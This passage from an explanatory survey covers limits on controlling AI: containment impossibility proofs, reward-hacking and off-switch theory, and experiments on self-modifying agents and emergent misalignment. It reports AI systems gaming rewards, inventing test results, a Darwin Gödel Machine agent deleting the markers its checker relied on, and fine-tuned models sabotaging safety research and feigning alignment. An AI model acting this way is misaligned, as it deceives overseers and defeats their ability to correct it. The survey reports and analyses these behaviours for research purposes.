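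The paper extends its argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. This step assumes that such a machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. Containing the machine, as the paper defines it, means blocking it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. No algorithm can do this, because it would require a general test for harm.

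The assumption that a system can run any program has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. Users instead restrict which files a program can open, and they close the program if something goes wrong.

The proof rules out only a test that is right about every program. People can still settle particular cases, even hard ones. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 the best known example with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs of that size seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. The general problem is undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration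 called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

A test can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. It then never lets a harmful program through, although it also rejects some harmless ones. Compilers for many programming languages do this when they reject code that might confuse numbers with text. A time limit also helps, because the proof depends on a program that may run for any length of time before it does harm. A tester can learn whether a program does harm in its first million steps on a known input by running it in isolation for that many steps. If the program reacts to the world, she has to repeat this for every input the world might supply, which is practical only if there are few of them.

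### Checking a restricted system

Suppose the brake controller on a warehouse robot has 10 bits of state, meaning ten yes-or-no facts about its speed and surroundings, so it can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. At each step it receives one of eight commands, encoded in 3 bits. That gives 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 combinations of state and command, and the controller's program fixes the next state for each.

A checking program starts at the initial state, marks every state that the eight commands lead to, and repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no new states. If no marked state has the robot moving at speed beside a person, the controller can never reach such a state. The check follows at most 8,192 transitions, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

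A learned model with billions of weights can send the commands. The check covers all eight commands in every reachable state, so its conclusion holds whatever the model learns to send. The spending cap works for the same reason. But the proof covers only the controller, so the robot could still hit someone if a sensor failed or if the engineer's list of dangerous states was incomplete.

Checking every possible state of a system becomes impractical as the system grows. A system with 100 bits of state has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to cover them all. Engineers can check larger systems by reasoning about large groups of states at once, but these methods are far from proving how a large language model will behave in general.

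Formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, works for narrow uses such as train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restricted checking for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. This argument is about usefulness and isn't part of their theorem. It is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify such a machine as a whole, but it doesn't rule out verifying the payment system or brake controller through which the machine acts, since these can stay simple however complex the machine becomes. Such components stop only the harms their designers could define, so a spending cap wouldn't prevent harm from bad advice that a person chooses to follow.

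Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on impossibility results and other arguments from many fields. In one argument, a machine carries out every order literally. If someone orders it to disobey, it can neither comply nor refuse without contradiction, so this kind of control can never be complete. He also points out that nobody has shown that people can control a machine much more capable than themselves.

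The lack of a proof that control is possible is a fair challenge to anyone who plans to build such a machine, but it does not show that control is impossible. The word "fully" also sets a very high standard. An operator who gives the paradoxical order can still cut the power. Undecidability limits prediction, but she can stop a machine without predicting what it will do. Yampolskiy's conclusion is most plausible for a machine that could get around every barrier people know how to build. The theorems do not settle whether such a machine is possible, which is an empirical question.

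### When a score is safe to optimise

The robot that covered its own camera earned a high score without cleaning the floor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out which scores make this kind of failure impossible. In the paper, the true reward measures what people want, and the proxy is the score that training increases. The proxy is hackable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

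In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for the attic alone and nothing for the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much as the attic.

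Small differences in value can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is safe if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together higher than the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

So far the robot has had only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. If it cleans only the kitchen every day, it scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy that ignores the kitchen. If it instead tosses a coin each day, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward, so the proxy that was safe for eight fixed policies is hackable once the robot can randomise.

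Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that a system can raise its proxy score while lowering its true one. When all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. We can therefore picture policies as points on a map, with each score as a plane above it. Unless one plane is flat or both slope in the same direction, there is a direction in which the proxy score rises and the true score falls. Random policies fill the map without gaps, so the system can take a small step in that direction. A finite list may contain no policy that such a step would reach, and for any finite list with some variety in behaviour,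 there is always an unhackable proxy that simplifies or changes the true ranking.

The theorem also holds for the set of policies that score within any small margin of the best, so restricting attention to good policies does not avoid the problem. A designer who cannot write down exactly what people want should therefore assume that the proxy is hackable.

A hackable proxy does not guarantee that hacking will occur, however, because the definition counts every badly ranked pair of policies, even policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to everyday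 concerns. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. By this standard, a robot that cleans only the attic is hacking if it replaces a cleaner who did two rooms, but not if it replaces one who did a single room.

The theorem also suggests that developers can exert some control by limiting the policies available to the system or how strongly training optimizes the proxy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe setting, then testing the policy before deployment.

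### Faster search towards the wrong target

Limits on optimisation become more important when a system directs its own improvement by generating variants of itself, testing them and keeping the best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process with a single number, the probability that an agent chooses one action over another. In the paper's numerical illustration, a change in the environment moves the best value from 0.4 to 0.6. In each generation, every variant moves a random part of the way from the current value to a target. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

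Suppose the evaluator has the wrong target, 0.7. In the paper's illustration, a variant closes at most half of the gap to the target, so a single variant closes a quarter on average. Learning then closes a tenth of the rest, so each generation leaves 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of the gap it started with. With nine variants, the best one closes 45% on average, leaving 0.55 × 0.9 = 49.5% after learning. If we replace the random draws with these averages, the agent's behaviour develops as follows.

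| Generation | One variant | Nine variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Both agents improve at first, pass the right value of 0.6 and then get worse, and the agent with more variants starts getting worse sooner. The evaluator still records progress in every generation. Lo and Zhao proved that the agent's error, measured against the evaluator's target, shrinks at exactly the rate it would if the target were correct. Its true loss settles above zero, and generating more variants makes the loss settle faster without reducing it.

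Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, but real searches can stall or move in other directions.

The model also contains a group that behaves correctly from the start. This group eventually takes over because reproduction depends on real outcomes, not on the evaluator. If it begins as one individual in 10,000, it takes roughly 400 generations to reach half the population when the evaluator's target is 0.7. When the target is 0.62, it takes nearly 11,000, because a smaller error gives the correct group a smaller advantage.

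A company with a single agent has no such group to rely on, so a person has to compare results with what users want. In the example, anyone who checked real outcomes after each generation could have stopped the agent close to 0.6. Limiting computing resources would also slow the drift. According to Lo and Zhao, an agent that optimizes only for speed will generate as many variants as its resources allow, but one that is penalized for each variant will generate a finite number.

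### Retraining on data the system has influenced

A system can drift even when its evaluator measures the right thing, because the system's predictions may change what the evaluator measures. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), an app predicts the fastest route, and so many drivers follow the prediction that the route becomes congested. Researchers call this performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave the problem its modern mathematical form in 2020, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) summarises later work.

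Suppose a video service forecasts how many minutes a day a user will spend on short clips. Left alone, she would watch for 10 minutes. But the service promotes clips in proportion to its forecast, and each forecast minute adds e minutes to her viewing. Every week it retrains, and the new forecast is whatever she actually watched:

next value = 10 + e × current value

| Round of retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
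|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With e = 0.5, the forecast settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and each round halves the remaining distance. With e = 1.2, every increase is 20% larger than the one before, so the forecast grows without limit. By round 19 it exceeds the 1,440 minutes in a day, so something outside the rule would have to stop it.

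The general theorem works much the same way. Suppose two versions of a model differ by a distance d, and the data they produce differ by at most L × d, where L limits how much the data change with the model. Retraining on those data gives two new versions that differ by at most β/γ times the difference in the data. Here β measures how strongly the data pull on the model, and γ measures how sharply the loss (the error that training reduces) rises as the model moves away from its best setting. After one round, the two versions are therefore at most ρ × d apart, where ρ = Lβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, every round brings them closer, and repeated retraining leads to a single stable model. With squared error as the loss, ρ in the video example is e.

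A stable system can still fail to do what its user wants. The forecast of 20 minutes is exactly right, so engineers who monitor its accuracy will see nothing wrong, yet the user watches twice as much as she would have chosen. Stability proofs for adaptive flight controllers have the same limit, since people still have to choose what the aircraft should do. The video service has two simple controls. It can weaken its promotion, which lowers e, or stop promoting clips to a small random group of users, whose viewing would show that the figure without feedback is 10 minutes.

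In the video example, 20 is at least the best value by the service's own measure, because it makes the error zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable model can instead be the worst one available. In a simple version of its example, a model has one setting θ, the data respond as z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining treats z as fixed and picks the θ that minimises the loss, which is θ = z. Starting from θ = 2, it gives 1.5, then 1.125, and approaches 0. This convergence is guaranteed because ρ is 0.75. But when z changes with θ, the loss is −0.25θ², which is −1 at θ = 2 and rises to 0, its highest possible value, at the stable point. Each round of retraining therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it once the data respond.

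In many real settings the guarantee does not hold. Farina and Perdomo point out that people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in outcomes. For example, suppose a group of patients has an 80% risk of a disease, which treatment would reduce to 20%, and a doctor treats anyone with a forecast risk of at least 50%. If the model predicts 80%, the doctor treats the patients and only 20% fall ill. After retraining, the model predicts 20%, the doctor treats nobody, and 80% fall ill. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever, and no single forecast is correct.

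A model can avoid this trap by choosing at random between forecasts. Suppose it gives half the patients a forecast just above 50% and the other half one just below. The doctor treats the first half, and 50% of all the patients fall ill, as predicted. Farina and Perdomo proved that a stable random mixture exists whenever the loss is convex, however predictions affect the data. Their method also finds one with far fewer trial models than earlier methods needed. Each tenfold gain in precision adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas with earlier methods it multiplied the number. This matters because a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

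The stable mixture is a poor result for the patients, though. Half of them go without a treatment that would have helped, and 50% fall ill, compared with 20% if the doctor had treated everyone. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions are always achievable, whatever their influence on events, but are often undesirable.

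### The off-switch game

An operator who notices a problem can turn the system off, unless the system has disabled the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a rational machine would leave its switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot is programmed to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what the human values.

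Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A perfect human would allow the action if it is worth +10 and block it if it is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

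Deferring to the human is best because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. If she always decides correctly, this holds whatever the robot believes. She blocks every action with a negative outcome, which makes the result zero, and allows every action with a positive one. The average outcome from deferring is therefore never lower than if the robot acted at once or shut itself down.

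If the human makes the wrong choice with probability r, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − r) − 0.4 × 20 × r = 6 − 14r. With a 10% error rate that is 4.6, which is still better than acting without asking (−2) or switching off (0). If the error rate is above 3/7, or about 43%, the robot does better by switching itself off.

Suppose the robot becomes certain that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 10, and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − r), where r is the human's error rate. The robot therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to one who makes any errors. Deferring can be worse even if the robot isn't certain. At a 10% error rate, a robot that is 95% sure expects 8.5 from acting and 8.45 from deferring. A robot that grows more confident each time its owner approves an action could therefore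 lose its reason to wait for her, even though nobody has changed its goal. This can happen when its confidence is mistaken, which is when she most needs the switch.

The mathematics does not imply that machines should always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a big red off switch would be irresponsible in a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They also found that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but produces less value, and that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

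In analyzing human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the machine's beliefs about human preferences follow a bell curve and that the human errs less often as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered other forms of limited human rationality and again found that a machine must be uncertain about human preferences to leave its off switch alone.

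Private information causes a more serious problem, because it can give a machine reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot has code that will delete files for a user. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the robot knows which of the two the code suits. Modern code would crash an old system. If the robot always asks, a user with the old system does best to refuse every time, even though some of the code would have worked. A robot with the older code may therefore do better to run it without asking. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly, and it would have no reason to bypass her.

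Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source, and then decide whether to act. Their game also covers only one decision, whereas a deployed agent makes thousands.

The game describes an ideal design. Today's language-model agents do not come with an explicit estimate of how likely an action is to please their users, so developers cannot simply set the uncertainty to a safe level. They can instead put the switch out of the agent's reach, for example in a cloud account whose password the agent does not have. This control does not depend on the agent's estimates, but it fails if the agent can obtain the password.

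## What experiments find when AI systems are trained further or change themselves

Theorems about imperfect scores show that training can move a system away from what people want, but they do not show how far real systems move. To measure this, researchers let a model or an agent adapt and compare it with a copy that did not adapt, or that adapted to different material. If the first starts to misbehave and the copy does not, the first system's adaptation is the likely cause.

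Many of these experiments measure safety by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for malware, for example, so a fall in refusals means the model has moved away from its developer's intent. It may still be doing what its user intended, since the person who asked for malware now gets it. Other experiments look for behaviour that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question.

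### Agents that improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the steps by which an agent calls models and combines their answers). They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended.

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models that had already trained themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe on standard tests, and safety could fall even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers ran Absolute Zero training for 200 steps and tested the models every 10 steps, safety drifted downwards over the whole run. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its caution more completely.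 It avoided phishing websites before its self-training and clicked on them afterwards. A short course of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

An agent can also start refusing fewer harmful requests while its weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a benchmark of real software faults three times and write itself notes on strategies. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. They did not test unrelated notes of the same length, so the drop could have come from the lessons in the notes or from the added text alone.

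In another test of memory, researchers wrote histories for 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, and gave them to seven leading models. In one case, a medical agent with a record of success at reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. This behavior is reward hacking through stored memory. The figure is weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice, because the researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut tempting.

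They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built up its own history. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. The logs showed that shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned from this to hand out refunds. This was a single scenario with ten test questions, but it matters for supervision because a sudden change can do its damage between monthly checks that would be frequent enough to catch the slow decline in the self-trained models. A cap on refunds would still limit the loss in such a case.

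Experiments on tools that agents write and store give weaker evidence of drift. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked a harmless archive, which gave it a reason to write a tool, and then received an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In 34.5% of cases the stored tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool before storing it could therefore have caught only about half of the failures. But the main results don't include agents that wrote a new tool for each task, and such agents might have made just as many mistakes.

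Agents also adopt tools that other people have written. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them. When it was instructed, in a line or two of text, to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious samples still got through.

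An automatic optimiser called AFlow improved a coding agent's test results by revising its workflow over 20 rounds. The workflow began as a single call to a model and ended as three separate attempts followed by a step that combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new workflow looked innocuous. Shao and colleagues found that the last step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

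If a model refuses on each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently of the other attempts, it refuses on all three only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. A step that always passes over refusals when it can would therefore produce almost exactly the observed drop. The match may be partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

The researchers tried to repair the memory and workflow agents by adding a warning to their instructions. They told the memory agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, and they told the workflow agent's combining step to pay attention to safety. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

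| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the warning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Stored notes | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

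The damage was reversible, even though the two warnings brought only partial recovery. Both were meant to remove the side effect while keeping the adaptation. Because the weights had not changed, an operator could restore the original agent by deleting the notes or returning to the one-step workflow, but this would also remove whatever skill the agent had gained.

### Narrow training with broad effects

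Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

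It also changed in ways unrelated to code. In reply to ordinary questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. On eight selected questions, another model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, which roughly means malicious or harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was trained the same way, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

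Several comparisons narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. That model also did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training examples, since an assistant that secretly inserts flaws into someone's program appears malicious.

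Training data can cause misalignment even when it looks harmless. In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained another copy on the sequences without that instruction. The copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the question resembled the training examples in format. Some of the numbers, such as 666, had sinister associations that a careful reader might have noticed. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test, in which researchers took numbers from a model that was already misaligned and discarded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the rest could still cause misalignment. A company that trains a model on another model's output therefore cannot rely on reading the data and also has to test the resulting model.

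Some models are much more prone to the effect than others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the other 12 models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three more did so in one. The two that became misaligned both times were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the 20% figure came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

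The two groups disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Betley and colleagues followed one model with 32 billion weights and concluded that simple measures such as stopping early would probably not work, because the new skill and the misalignment were too closely linked. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, they could pick a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task without measurable misalignment. In the other two, the last copy without measurable misalignment had learned 75% and 87% of the task.

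Early stopping looks like a usable control, but only for a developer who runs tests to find out when to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping points after testing every saved copy and comparing it with a model trained on secure code. A copy that passes such tests may still behave badly. When the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, an early copy of one of the two large models behaved much like the fully trained version, though the early copy of the other did not.

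### Causes and repair

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a partial explanation inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which people can interpret. They compared these patterns before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. One pattern that grew stronger is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

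They tested whether this pattern caused the behaviour by changing its strength directly. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found related changes in several models, where patterns linked to manipulation and sarcasm grew stronger and those linked to refusal and empathy grew weaker. However, most of the patterns that changed had no obvious connection with safety.

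The toxic persona pattern could give developers an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the usual tests found no misalignment at that level. Misalignment became visible at about 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers knew what they were looking for, though, and it is less clear that the method would reveal misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

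Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment could be reversed quickly. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health examples seem to have suppressed the broader misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

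Studies from 2026 partly confirm this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of harmful and corrective training on three smaller models. Misalignment was low after most of the corrective training, whether or not it matched the original fault. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), misalignment also fell sharply when a model was again trained on harmless data, however long the harmful training had lasted. But in the same experiments, models trained to be safer became unsafe just as readily when trained on unsafe examples, so a model that is easy to correct may also be easy to make unsafe again.

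Two other studies are more cautious. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a handful of good examples repaired models almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, repair was no longer instant, and training could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The paper suggests that some reported misalignment may also be a surface effect of the training data. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put a Llama 3.1 model through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. With one corrective dataset, the first round of repair lowered the model's score for unsafe behaviour from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds neither kind of training had much effect and the score settled at about 0.77. The model also became slightly less useful overall. A developer who expects to make repeated corrections would do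 better to keep a clean copy of the model from before the harmful training.

It may also be possible to prevent the change during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked the model from using the internal directions associated with a bad persona. The misalignment did not return when the model was trained on the data a second time. Earlier work cited in the paper used a milder penalty on such patterns, which failed during the second pass because the model learned a way around it.

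### Cheating that spreads

The insecure-code experiments start from examples that people chose because they were bad. Ordinary training on imperfect scores could have the same effect without any such examples, which would be more worrying. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in November 2025 by using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged research on AI safety and pretended to share their developers' aims.

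The most reliable remedy in that study was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other misconduct. Betley and colleagues found something similar when users openly asked for insecure code. The likely reason is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as dishonest.

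Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers, so a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its code or ending the program before any test ran. The model's instructions included hints about these tricks. Afterwards, the researchers put the model in scenarios where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or invent a violation to frame a colleague. They combined ten such measures into one score, where a higher score means worse behavior.

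| Training | Does the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| The same tasks, with permission to cheat | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Tasks with the loopholes closed | No | No comparable rise |
| Documents approving of cheating, then tasks with faulty tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

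The documents in the last row were an attempt to protect a model in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented articles that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debate and approving of its own cheating when asked. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. All four runs with the documents scored worse than all five without them, which would happen by chance once in 126 times if the documents made no difference. A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected the opposite result, so developers need to test a model's behaviour again after each round of training.

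It is not yet clear how generally learning to cheat leads to other misbehavior, or how generally inoculation prompting prevents it. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment. Closing the loopholes keeps models from learning to cheat in the first place, but this is much easier with 103 known problems than with the huge collections of tasks that companies use to train their largest models.

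### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code instead of its weights. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple programming agent built on a frozen model. The agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a change to its code, and makes a new version with that change. The researchers score each version on programming tasks and store it in an archive if it can still edit code. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the starting point for further changes. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

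The agent sometimes wrote out what looked like test results when it had run no tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from a company involved in the work, explains that these invented results stayed in the agent's working text, and that the agent later took them as proof that its changes had passed.

Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this habit of inventing tool results. Their code inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, it was imitating a tool it had not used, and that version of the agent lost points. They told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking program from it, because they had found that it cheated more often when it could see the program. One version still reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, by deleting the code that inserted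 the markers. The checker then found nothing wrong, although the agent was still inventing results.

This is reward hacking by a system that edits its own code. It resembles the case that Lo and Zhao analysed mathematically, in which a faulty evaluator records progress as behaviour gets worse. Without intervention, the process would have favoured the cheating version as a parent for later ones. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive recorded every change, so they could read the deleted lines. They also kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and did not use them for real work.

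The researchers had kept the checking program out of the agent's reach, but the checker depended on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. A record of tool use made outside that code would have been harder to remove. The experiment gives no reason to think that this gap in the control was impossible to close.

Another version from the same run scored 1.67 by recording tool use more carefully and removing invented results from its output. This only partly solved the problem, but Zhang and colleagues found no cheating in it. Self-modification can therefore make a system more or less reliable, and the researchers would have picked the wrong version if they had relied on the score alone.

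### Correction and frequency outside the laboratory

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, are more pessimistic about correction. They sorted attacks on self-changing agents into 25 categories and judged that 17 had no effective defence. They also call changes to weights irreversible because, unlike changes to stored text, they cannot be undone precisely.

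Both claims are narrower than they sound. Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if it changes itself without a person approving each step, so their analysis leaves out human approval, one of the more obvious controls. Restoring a saved copy of a model's weights still fully undoes a change, but it also erases everything the model has learned since, so operators have a reason to save copies often.

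In all the experiments described here, the researchers could retrain the system, restore an earlier version or stop using it. None of the experiments tested a system that could prevent this, so they cannot show that drift ever becomes impossible to correct. Other researchers have tested whether models resist shutdown, but mostly without varying what the models had learned beforehand.

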